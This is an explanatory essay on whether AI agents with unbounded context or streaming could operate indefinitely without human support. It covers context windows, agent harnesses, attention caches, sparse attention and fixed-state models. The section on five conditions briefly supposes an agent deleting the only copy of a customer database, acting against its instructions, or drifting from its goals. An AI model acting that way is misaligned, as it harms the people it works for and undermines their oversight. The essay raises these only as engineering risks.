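# Could AI systems with unbounded context and streaming operation run autonomously without end, and what would it take?

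## What a context window is, and what unbounded, streaming and indefinite mean

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers increasingly run these models as agents, which work in many steps, such as searching the web, writing and testing code, answering email or watching a data feed. The leading models of 2026 can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, and much research aims to extend or remove that limit. If it were removed, could an agent run without end, and without people to keep it going? The answer depends partly on engineering and partly on what "unbounded", "streaming" and "indefinite" mean, because people use each of these words in more than one sense.

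### Tokens and the context window

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in its Gemini models averages about four characters, so 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words.

To produce text, the model uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the end. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes roughly 700 rounds. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn input into probabilities, and they don't change in ordinary use. The text the model receives must therefore contain all the information specific to the job. A second call to the same model has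 no access to the earlier text unless a program sends it again.

A context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. It commonly covers both the input and the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes a model with a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and at most 128,000 can be output.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer models with context windows of about one million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million for all four current Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2; the older Claude Opus 4.1 had 200,000. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 for the company's two latest models, priced at $8 and $2 per million input tokens. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out on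 17 November 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives up to one million, and AI Toolbox, a third-party site, lists 1,048,576 for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

Paying more no longer buys a longer context window. Haiku 5.5 starts at $0.10 per million input tokens and Fable 5.2 costs $8, but both accept a million tokens. Models still differ in how much they can write in one go. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google raised that limit for Gemini 4 Argon from 64,000 tokens to one million, so that long tasks need fewer separate sessions.

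Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second without a break. It would fill a million-token window in about five and a half hours, not counting anything it reads. In a full day it would write 4.3 million tokens, so a ten-million-token window would last a little over two days. In the practitioner's guide *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) expects no window on the field's roadmap to hold a 24-hour run. The speed here is an assumption, but steady input fills any finite window after a time equal to the window's size divided by the input rate.

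A system with unbounded context has no fixed limit on how much input it can process in one run, whereas even a very large window has a limit. The system may not remember all of that input, however. For example, a program that keeps a running average of temperature readings needs to store only the average and the count. It could take readings for a century, but nobody could recover an individual reading from it. A language model with unbounded context may similarly lose details of its earlier input. How much it keeps, and in what form, depends on the design.

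### From a model to an agent

A model by itself only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it chooses actions, sees their results and continues. The ordinary software that runs the loop is called the harness, though some engineers call it a "scaffold".

In each turn of the loop, the harness sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools it may use and the record of the work so far. The model writes a request, such as to run a program's tests. The harness runs the tests, adds the output to the record and calls the model again, so the record grows with every turn. If a turn adds 5,000 tokens, a million-token window holds 200 turns. The harness then has to end the session, drop some material or replace older material with a summary (compaction).

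In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) write that a harness includes the control loop, the isolated environment where tools run, the layer that reads and writes memory, and the logic for retries and recovery. They report a recurring finding that the harness, rather than the model, often limits how long a task an agent can complete. They list as an open problem how much of this ability comes from the harness and how much from the model.

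A harness can be as small as the "Ralph loop" Osmani describes, a short script that picks the next unfinished item from a task file, calls the agent, runs checks, appends what happened to a progress file, updates the task list and starts again. The model begins each round with an empty window and reads what it needs from disk. The progress file grows, so someone has to decide which parts the model should read each round. But this setup already lets an agent keep working past the limit of its context window without a new kind of model, and anyone who claims that the window is what prevents today's agents from running endlessly has to account for that.

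### Long context, long task, long memory, long running time

Chen and colleagues complain that the literature conflates properties of different things. Context length is a property of the model, the number of tokens it can attend to at once. Task length is a property of the work, the number of decisions or actions that must follow one another. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, which has it if information from one step or session is still available at a later one. One should also distinguish running time, the hours or months that elapse.

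A long context, a long task and memory can each occur without the others. Someone who gives a model a 2,000-page court file and asks one question uses a long context, but the job takes a single step, ends within minutes and saves nothing for later. An agent told to rename 10,000 files one after another has a long task. The folder shows which files remain, so the agent can work with a short context and no memory, and it may finish the same day. For memory alone, Chen and colleagues give the example of a system that only stores a user's preferences between short, otherwise unconnected exchanges.

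Running time alone is the case that matters most for endless operation. A scheduler can wake an agent every hour for months or years, have it check one gauge and send a warning if the reading is too high, then shut it down. Each session lasts seconds and passes nothing on to the next.

Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a working system similar to that gauge-reader, but with memory. Springdrift operated on 19 days of a 23-day period and took input from a human operator, a scheduler and an email inbox. At the start of each cycle, its harness assembles a fresh preamble from records on disk. The preamble is about 2,000 tokens by default, or 0.2% of a million-token window. Brady is reporting on his own system, with one installation and one operator, and calls the evidence illustrative, but one example is enough to show that a system can run for weeks without keeping all that time in context.

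Tasks can also be longer than the context window. Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks and improves its output by using its own notes. If the claim is right, those tasks were longer than any window the company lists. The "time horizon" that evaluators use to rate agents is a separate measure. It is based on how long a task takes a skilled human, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in one hour.

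### Two senses of streaming

In one sense, streaming is about continuity. Text keeps arriving and the model keeps processing it, with no reset between one task or turn and the next. In the other sense it is about timing. An ordinary chat model receives a complete message, answers it and waits, whereas a system that streams in this sense takes in new input while it is still reasoning or acting. OpenAI describes a step in that direction for GPT-6, asynchronous tool calling, which lets the model go on reasoning or call other tools before an earlier tool has returned its result. (Developers also say "streaming" when they send an answer to the user piece by piece, which has no bearing on how long a system can run.)

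A telephone assistant that callers can interrupt responds in real time, even if it keeps nothing after the call. A model that reads a year of server logs without a reset and reports only at the end has continuity, but it doesn't have to respond as the input arrives. An endless stream of input does not by itself require a streaming model. The "ambient" agents that Osmani describes, which act on a feed of events for content moderation or inbox triage, may need neither real-time response nor continuity, since a harness can open a new session for each event.

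Unbounded context is related to continuity. Timing matters separately, because an agent that receives no input during a ten-minute tool call can miss an instruction to stop.

### No planned end, and nobody needed

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state and a criterion for checking whether the system has reached it. Repairing a software fault and completing a month-long migration both fit this definition. Running a shop or watching a network for intruders does not, because the work is ongoing and has no end state.

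Slow decay can be harmless in a run that ends, but in an open-ended run it eventually becomes a problem unless something reverses it. If clutter in the agent's notes would ruin its work after a year, a week-long run would end long before the problem appeared, so a perfect result over that week is poor evidence of how the agent would do over a year.

"Autonomous" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the system chooses its own actions or that it needs no human support, and a system can easily have one without the other. A nightly backup script may run for years unattended without choosing anything. A coding agent may choose hundreds of commands in an hour while a person starts it, pays for it and reviews its work. Springdrift is somewhere between the two. Brady reports that its software handled 714 language model timeouts and several sub-agent crashes without manual intervention. It could therefore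 restart without human help, but it still had an operator.

Indefinite autonomous operation, in the demanding sense, means that a system does useful work with no planned end and needs no human to correct, restart or supply it. A process that idles for ten years doesn't qualify, because it does no useful work. "Indefinite" doesn't mean eternal, since any machine may break. People may still be the agent's customers or write the emails it answers.

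### The five conditions

The argument that unbounded context would suffice is short. Agents stop or lose the thread when their windows fill, so if the window has no limit, they need not stop. The conclusion follows only if nothing else ends a run, and several other things can. An agent that works indefinitely on its own has to meet five conditions together:

1. Input can continue at bounded cost. The price of handling the next token must not keep climbing as the past grows, as it does where a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones.
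2. What matters from the past stays usable. The system must be able to find an old fact and act on it, which is more than having it stored somewhere.
3. The system repairs its errors before they become fatal, a fatal error being one from which it cannot recover without outside help.
4. Goals and rules persist. After a year the agent still pursues what its principals asked for, within the limits they set, unless they have changed either.
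5. Money, computing and permission keep coming, with no person needed to renew them.

A context limit restricts how much text a system can take in and how much of it stays accessible, so removing the limit directly affects the first two conditions. It does not by itself meet the other three. An agent can have a complete record of deleting the only copy of a customer database and still be unable to restore it. It can have its original instructions in context, word for word, and still act against them. It can also have a full history of its payments and lack the money for the next bill.

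Unbounded context would also have indirect effects, some helpful and some harmful. Osmani attributes part of the drift in agents' goals to repeated summarising, because the original aim is preserved less accurately each time the harness condenses the record. An agent with unbounded context would need fewer summaries, which would weaken this cause of drift. But a context that never resets also keeps its mistakes, so a wrong conclusion from March, or a misleading message from a stranger, can still influence the work in June. According to Osmani, Anthropic found summaries insufficient for very long jobs and had the harness close the session and rebuild it from a structured handoff file. For some purposes, then, a fresh start is an advantage, and an agent whose context never resets would lose it.

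Removing the limit does not guarantee even the first two conditions. A design may accept endless input but be too expensive to keep running, or it may store the past in a form that the model cannot use well. Osmani notes that performance already declines as a window fills, well before the hard limit, so the usable context is often smaller than the advertised one. The Ralph loop and Springdrift try to meet the same two conditions from outside the model, using short sessions and records on disk. For some jobs, a folder of text files may work well enough that unbounded context is unnecessary.

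## How a model can read an endless stream, and how much of it it can use

Most current language models use attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Both the computing resources needed to process more input and the model's use of earlier input depend on attention.

### Attention and the key-value cache

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes three more vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of earlier information would help at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value encodes the information itself.

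When a new token arrives, the layer does the following:

1. It computes the token's query, key and value.
2. It multiplies the query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score. A high score means a close match.
3. It turns the scores into weights, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. This function, the softmax, makes all the weights positive and makes them add up to one.
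4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The sum goes on to the rest of the layer.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, side by side, and each head has its own queries.

A token draws only on the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same when more text arrives. The software can therefore compute them once and store them in what is called the key-value cache. The model then doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at every step, but it still has to compare each new token's query with every stored key. The millionth token needs a million comparisons per head. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work.

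The cache grows by a fixed amount per token:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the cache holds both a key and a value. The head dimension is the length of each of these vectors. The formula counts key-value heads rather than query heads because in many models several query heads share one set of keys and values.

In a large model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token adds 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, to the key-value cache. A single conversation of a million tokens therefore takes 328 GB. Ordinary attention also reads the whole cache for each new token, so generating 50 tokens a second at that length would require the hardware to move 16 TB every second. A year at that speed is 1.58 billion tokens, and the cache would reach about 517 TB. It would grow by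 the same amount the next year, so adding memory only delays the point at which it runs out.

### Why a sliding window breaks down

An engineer can keep memory and time per token constant by storing only the most recent keys and values, say the last 1,024, and dropping the oldest whenever a new token comes in. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that ordinary models run this way fail as soon as the first token of the text leaves the cache.

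Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to pick from five equally likely tokens. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a cache of the latest 1,024 tokens. When the cache held the book's first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Losing the initial tokens raised perplexity less in other models. On a longer stream of books, Falcon-7B's rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

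The first four tokens of a book still matter 60,000 tokens later, though hardly for their content. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one even when nothing in the past is relevant to the current token, so the model has to put the surplus somewhere. In training, the initial tokens are the only ones available to almost every later position, so models learn to put the surplus there. The researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In most layers of Llama-2-7B, the first token often got more than half of all the weight, even from a position 4,096 tokens into the text.

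A small example shows why removing a sink does so much damage. Suppose the first token has a score of 5 and three recent tokens each have a score of 0. The first token gets 98% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.7%. Without the first token, each of the three gets 33%, fifty times as much as before. Training has adapted the rest of the network to a small contribution from these three tokens, and it now receives a much larger one.

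### Fluent without end, but with no memory beyond the window

Xiao and colleagues' method, StreamingLLM, needs no retraining. It keeps the first four tokens permanently and a rolling window of recent tokens. Models work badly with token positions higher than any they met in training, so StreamingLLM counts positions within the cache instead of in the original text. The position numbers therefore never exceed the cache size, however long the stream gets.

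The researchers ran it on 100 books joined end to end, more than 4 million tokens, with models from four families, and perplexity stayed stable. At 50 tokens a second, 4 million tokens last only about 22 hours, so the case for "infinite" length rests more on the design, in which nothing grows as the stream gets longer, than on this test.

StreamingLLM's often-quoted speed-up of 22.2 times is the highest per-token figure, measured on one graphics card, over a method that rebuilds all the keys and values in the window for every new token. That slower method also produces good text with bounded memory, so a model could already write indefinitely before StreamingLLM, but too slowly to be practical.

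In a test closer to ordinary use, Llama-2-70B-Chat received a continuous stream of school science questions. It answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly, compared with 91.3% when it got each question separately. With a plain sliding window it got 0.1% right, and with attention over the full stream it ran out of memory.

Xiao and colleagues write that their method does not extend the model's context window or improve its long-term memory. To test this, they fed a stream of short lines to a version of Llama-2-7B adapted for a context of 32,000 tokens and asked it for facts from a set distance back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three cache sizes.

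| Tokens between fact and question | Cache of 2,048 | Cache of 4,096 | Cache of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 85.8 | 84.6 | 77.7 |
| 1,840 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 73.8 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 61.6 | 40.5 |
| 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 45.7 |
| 13,800 | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the fact has left the cache, accuracy is zero. Information could in theory travel further than the window, because each layer reads the output of the layer below, which has already mixed in slightly older text, but this didn't help in these tests. The top row of the table also shows that a larger cache made the model worse at recalling a fact from only 460 tokens back, where it didn't need the extra context.

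The loss matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent's assignment usually comes at the beginning and four tokens are too few to hold it. On questions about long stories, a cache with 4 initial tokens and 3,496 recent ones scored 11.6, and one with 1,750 of each scored 18.2. Xiao and colleagues think the first version probably lost important parts of the prompt. An engineer can pin the instructions in the cache, using a fixed amount of space, and the agent would then retain them but still have no record of what it did yesterday.

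Models have been able to produce fluent text indefinitely, with constant memory, since 2023. If endless operation still needs a breakthrough in streaming, it must require more than this ability.

### Reading a small part of a large past

Another approach keeps the whole past but stores it compactly, and reads only a small part of it for each new token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two such models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, that each accept a million tokens. Most of their layers alternate between two forms of attention.

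One form merges every 4 tokens into a single cache entry, an average whose weights the model computes from the tokens, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. A small indexer then scores every entry against the current token, using short keys and low-precision arithmetic to save compute. V4-Pro applies full attention to only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries, and V4-Flash to only 512. This is called sparse attention. In V4-Pro, the selected entries represent about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the million.

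The other form merges 128 tokens into one entry. That leaves about 7,800 entries for a million tokens, few enough for the model to attend to all of them. Such heavy averaging must blur detail, but it gives the model a coarse view of the whole context. Both forms also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The models also have attention sinks, in a tidier form than StreamingLLM's. Each head has a learned number that contributes only to the softmax denominator. The weights on real tokens can then add up to less than one, even nearly zero, so no token has to absorb leftover attention.

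According to DeepSeek, the cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size that a conventional design with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128 would need. At that ratio, the 328 GB in the example above would shrink to under 7 GB. V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as the company's previous model, V3.2, which already used sparse attention.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further, to 890 bytes per token, mainly through a new step in which layers share a cache. Of the model's 40 layers, 38 use the compressed past, but only four store a compressed cache, and the other 34 reuse what those four store. The 890 bytes can be derived from the design. Each entry has 512 four-bit numbers and another 128 for the indexer, and takes 356 bytes including the scale factors that four-bit numbers need. One of the four layers stores an entry for every token and the other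 three store one for every two tokens, so the total is 356 + 3 × 178 = 890 bytes per token.

At this size a million tokens take 0.89 GB, and the year-long stream takes 1.4 TB instead of 517 TB. An ordinary disk could hold that, but the design needs this part of the cache in the chip's fast memory while the model runs.

Computation per token has also become nearly constant for contexts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek estimates that it rises by only a quarter between a context of 4,000 tokens and one of a million, partly because the later indexers search at most 16,384 positions that an earlier one has selected. But an indexer still has to scan the entire past to select those positions, and that work grows with every token. If this growth stayed linear, computation per token would double at around four million tokens, which is 22 hours at 50 tokens a second. After a year it would be nearly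 400 times what it was at the start. A million tokens is also the longest context the model supports and the length to which DeepSeek extended the training sequences.

Sparse attention therefore makes a long past cheap without making an endless one affordable. An engineer could in principle combine it with a rolling window. A window of the last million tokens at 890 bytes each would never need more than 0.89 GB. Xiao and colleagues do say that their method can complement others that lengthen the context, and they showed it with two models extended to 32,000 tokens. The cliff at the edge of the window would remain, only further back. (Recurrent and state-space models avoid the growing cache altogether, by folding the past into a state of fixed size.)

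Agents often have to wait for a long computation or a person's reply, and an operator won't leave expensive chip memory occupied in the meantime. DeepSeek saves the compressed cache to disk and guarantees to keep it for at least 72 hours. After that, the model may have to read the entire record again. V4.1-Flash reduces the computation this takes by using 8 billion of its parameters per token when it reads, compared with 16 billion when it writes, but the operator of an agent that wakes once a week could still pay for it to reread its whole history each time.

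It isn't clear how much the compression reduces quality. On LongBench-V2, a test of long-document understanding, the untuned version of V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, and that of V4-Flash, with a cache four times as large, scored 44.7. V4.1-Flash is also a larger model with more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression. V4-Pro scored 51.5. Selection can also fail in a way that full attention can't. If the indexer gives a low score to the one entry that matters, the model answers without using it, even though it is in storage.

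### Sound and pictures that keep arriving

Text reaches an agent in bursts, when someone writes or a tool finishes, but a microphone or camera delivers input all the time, even when nothing is happening. A model that listens while it speaks has to keep up with that input. If sound arrives in slices of a tenth of a second, the model has a tenth of a second to process each slice and produce its own next bit of speech. If the work per slice grows with the length of the past, the model will eventually fall behind the conversation. A growing cache therefore limits how long a live speech system can work, whereas it mainly makes a text system more expensive to run.

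If a second of sound takes 25 tokens, a microphone alone would fill a million-token window in about 11 hours. Images use more tokens. V4.1-Flash takes still images rather than live video, but its design gives an idea of the scale. It cuts an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and merges these in blocks of nine, so an image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. One such image a second would fill the window in a little over 16 minutes. At the same rate, images of 546 by 546 pixels, which come to 169 tokens each, would fill it in about an hour and forty minutes.

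A live service therefore has to end the session, drop old material or condense it much sooner than a text service would. Dropping old material is often fine in conversation, where most replies depend on the last few minutes. But it would fail for a system that watches a car park and has to report in the evening whether a van has been there since the morning.

### How much of the window a model can use

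Usable context is the part of the input that a model can reliably act on. Its size depends on the task as well as the model. The same model may find a single odd sentence among 500,000 tokens but fail to combine ten facts spread over 50,000.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, lists earlier work on the gap between advertised and usable context. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that performance depends on where the relevant information is in the input, and is worst when it is in the middle. *Context Rot* (Hong and colleagues at the company Chroma, 2025) found that models did worse at the same task as the input grew longer. These results left open the possibility that the models simply failed to find the relevant passage, a problem that better search would solve.

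*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tests that explanation. The researchers gave five models problems in mathematics, question answering and coding, and checked that the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance still fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even at lengths well within what the models' makers claimed. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came right before the question, so position is unlikely to be the cause. According to Serval, the effect appears even when the added material is blank space or tokens that the model can't attend to.

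The effect ranges from 13.9% to 85%, so its size depends a lot on the model and the task, and the models are now at least a year old. But the result adds to the case for fresh starts, since an agent that keeps everything in its context may do each new piece of work worse than one that begins with a page of notes. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tests a similar remedy, prompting the model to recite the relevant evidence first and then solve the problem from the recitation, which turns a long-context task into a short one.

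Newer models do much better at pure retrieval. *DeepSeek-V4* evaluates three models at a million tokens on two tests. In MRCR, from OpenAI, the model has to reproduce the reply to one particular request among several near-identical ones in a long conversation. In CorpusQA, which DeepSeek considers closer to real use, the model answers questions about a large body of documents.

| Model | MRCR, 1 million tokens | CorpusQA, 1 million tokens |
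|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.3 | 53.8 |

DeepSeek ran its competitors' models itself and left out GPT-5.4 because too many queries to it got no response. Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what models can do in late 2026. Even the best of the three models got more than a quarter of the CorpusQA questions wrong. DeepSeek also found that its own models' retrieval was very stable up to 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the advertised window, and visibly worse beyond that.

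V4-Pro scored much higher when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Its score rose from 44.7 to 83.3 on MRCR and from 35.6 to 56.5 on CorpusQA. Perhaps reasoning helps for the same reason as recitation, because the model can copy what it needs to the end of the context and work from there. If so, usable context depends partly on how much computation the operator pays for at each step, and an agent may take thousands of steps a day, each of which adds to the bill.

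### Recognising, calculating and counting

Most of these tests give a model a long input followed by one question. An agent instead works in many small steps, and its own output accumulates in the context. Serval tested this situation and scored separate abilities at each step, whereas most earlier work scored only the final result.

The task was a ledger of 400 records, each with a four-character code, two integers and a random token. For each record, the model had to answer with one line giving a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead. Repeats came 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps after the original. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with written reasoning turned off. Serval ran 20 different ledgers and repeated them on a second machine. No run used more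 than 24,401 tokens of the 40,960-token window, so nothing dropped out of the context.

Each ability behaved differently over the run, and an overall success rate would have hidden these differences. The count was right in all 8,000 steps on both machines. Errors in the code or the sum stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step on the first machine, with no clear trend. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

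The rise in duplicate errors didn't come from short distances. For repeats 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. At 150 steps back, it missed 20 of 80. It also reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 cases in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second. Serval considers these false alarms compatible with interference, in which similar items become harder to tell apart as they accumulate. His design can't separate this from the effects of time or context length, because all three grow together.

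*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) studies a related kind of interference, from outdated values. When a fact changes, its older versions stay in the context and compete with the current one, and they accumulate in an open-ended run. After a year, a shop agent that changes a price every day has 364 outdated prices in its context and one current price. An archive that keeps everything makes this problem worse, while a design that overwrites old values avoids it.

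In a second set of runs, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count had been perfect until then, but it went wrong in all 20 ledgers on both machines. On the second machine, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong number. The sums and codes showed no clear change. At step 100 the added text had lengthened the prompt by only about 14%, so length alone is an unlikely cause. Serval suggests that the model may get the count by continuing the pattern of its previous lines, and that the irrelevant text disrupts the layout this depends on.

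Inserting helpful text did similar damage. When the inserted block listed the codes that had already appeared, duplicate errors on the second machine fell to about a quarter, but the count again failed in all 20 ledgers. Repeating the rules before every record, as an engineer might do to keep an agent on track, led to a duplicate error within 25 steps in every run, though this was tested on only 8 ledgers on one machine and 4 on the other. Adding notes or search results to the context can thus improve one ability and break another, and a developer would notice only by measuring both.

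These results come from one artificial task and one family of small models, and written reasoning may change them. The larger model handled duplicates much better. After step 173, the 8-billion-parameter model made its first duplicate error at a rate of 1.3% per step, and the 32-billion version at 0.046%. The larger model's rate is based on only two errors in 4,344 steps. If it is accurate, an agent that takes a thousand steps a day would still falsely report or miss a duplicate about once every two days.

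For anyone building a long-running agent, the most useful result is a way to keep the count right. Serval left the irrelevant block in place and added a short line before each record stating the last valid count. Over 200 steps, none of the 20 ledgers then had a counting error, compared with 15 without the line and 19 with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable, since the model often carried on from its own wrong number. The correct count came from the test software, which always had it. An agent running on its own would need an equally reliable source, such as a counter in ordinary code.

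## Compressing the past into a fixed-size state or into the model's weights

A sliding window discards old tokens, and even heavily compressed attention stores something for every token. Other designs merge each new token into a fixed-size block of numbers, called the state, and then discard the token. Memory use and work per token stay constant however long the system runs, so these designs meet the first condition for endless operation almost automatically. The second condition is harder to meet, because the state has to hold whatever will still matter later.

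### Segments, running sums and decay

Transformer-XL, an early design from 2019, splits text into segments and keeps each layer's outputs for the previous segment so that the next segment can attend to them. Each layer can reach one segment further back than the layer below it, so a model with 12 layers and 500-token segments can draw on at most about 6,000 past tokens.

*Leave No Context Behind* (2024) introduced Infini-attention, which keeps a trace of every segment of the input. The model uses ordinary attention within each segment and adds the segment's keys and values to a fixed-size memory matrix that later segments can query. *EdgeInfinite* (2025), which adapts the idea to small devices, updates the memory by adding the product of the (transformed) keys and values to it. With this kind of memory, models trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens, or even 5,000, could handle inputs of a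 million. But reading from the matrix gives a weighted average over the whole past. No token drops out abruptly, but after a million tokens, each contributes on average a millionth of the result.

Linear attention does something similar token by token. It leaves out the softmax, which needs all the scores at once, and weights each value by the raw product of query and key. The technical blogger codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* why this removes the need for a cache. For each token, the model multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the products to a running total. If the key and value have 128 numbers each, this total is a 128-by-128 grid. Multiplying a query by the grid gives exactly the same result as weighting all the past values one by one, but the model stores only 16,384 sums.

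The drawback is that every reading returns all the stored values at once. At most 128 keys of length 128 can be independent, so beyond 128 tokens some must overlap. If the keys point in random directions, the unwanted values combined are about as strong as the wanted one after 128 tokens, and about ten times as strong after 12,800.

Most current designs therefore let old content fade. Mamba and other state-space models, which come from the mathematics of systems that change over time, use the same basic rule:

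new state = decay × old state + new input

The decay is a number between 0 and 1. At a decay of 0.99, an input has 37% of its original strength after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. The state can't grow without limit, since with a constant input it levels off at 100 times the input's size. Keeping half of an input's strength after a day at 50 tokens a second would take a decay of about 0.99999984. A single fixed decay therefore forces a choice between keeping old content and making room for new content.

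Newer models compute the decay separately for every token. Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention computes 128 decay rates per head, one for each row of the grid, so one row can hold its content across a whole document while another loses most of it within a few tokens. The method also erases old values. Before writing a new value, it looks up what the state currently returns for that key and subtracts some or all of it. This suits the shop agent whose context held 364 outdated prices, because today's price can replace yesterday's. On three small memory tests that codepointer reports from the company's research, Mamba 2, which decays its state but doesn't erase old values, scored zero once the sequences reached 1,024 tokens.

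### Why current models mix a state with attention

*SpectralShift* (2026) lists several recent models that use linear attention in some of their layers, including MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H and Qwen3.5. Many of them accept up to a million tokens. Zhang (2025) claims in *Kimi Linear* that mixing linear and full attention beat full attention alone for the first time in fair comparisons, on both short and long contexts.

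The largest example is Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI released in July 2026. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention and the other 24 attend over the full past. codepointer calculates that the fixed state takes about 232 MB at 16 bits per number, regardless of input length. The 24 attention layers add 27,648 bytes per token, or 27.6 GB after a million tokens. At 50 tokens a second, they would add about 44 TB in a year.

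K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, keeps the 69 layers and gives the other 24 sparse attention, with an indexer that selects up to 2,048 past positions for each query. Raschka notes that all earlier tokens remain available for selection, so the model still has to store them. Memory use in these hybrids still grows, but more slowly. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) points out that a hybrid's memory use stays constant if its attention layers use a sliding window. But such a model can look up exact wording only within the window.

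A fixed state also changes how an operator restarts a system. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used program for running models, explains that a recurrent layer can resume only from a state saved at exactly the right point in the text. An hourly 232 MB snapshot takes little storage and helps the operator recover from a crash. Removing one bad item, such as a stranger's misleading message, is harder because its effect is mixed in with everything else in the state. The operator can only return to an earlier snapshot and replay the later input without the message.

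### How much a fixed state can hold

A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. If there are more possible histories than that, at least two must lead to the same state. From then on the model behaves identically after both, so it can't reproduce each of them word for word. An endless stream has an unlimited number of possible histories, so no fixed-size state can support verbatim recall of all of it, whatever the architecture or training.

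Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a sharper version for random text. A model with S possible states has a chance of less than S / D^L of correctly copying a text of L tokens drawn from a vocabulary of D tokens. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, or 17 bits per token, each token beyond what the state can store divides this upper bound by 131,072.

A 100 MB state holds 800 million bits. Random tokens at 17 bits each would fill it after 47 million tokens, or about 11 days at 50 tokens a second. Ordinary text takes less space because it is more predictable. At the perplexity of 5.4 that Llama-2-13B reached on a book, each token carries about 2.4 bits of new information, so a perfect compressor built on that model's predictions could fit about 76 days of such text in the same state. A larger state would take proportionally longer to fill, but the time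 would still be finite.

Trained models forget much sooner. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers (models that use attention) and fixed-state models, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples to learn the task as the fixed-state models did. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba, a fixed-state model, dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer. A transformer with a suitable position encoding stayed almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters.

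The researchers also compared existing Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar sizes trained on the same text. When asked for one number from a made-up phone book with at least 70 entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba (2.8 billion). The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text, so good prediction didn't imply good recall. Mamba was also worse than the transformers at copying natural text, even where its state had enough bits to hold the passage. Shuffling the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, hurt Mamba more than the transformers.

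These are small models from 2023, and later designs use their state better. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, 2026) reports about the same perplexity as Mamba 2 with half the state. This extends the limit by a constant factor. Moonshot AI kept 24 attention layers even in a model as large as K3, which suggests that it also thinks a state alone is not yet enough.

### What an agent needs to keep

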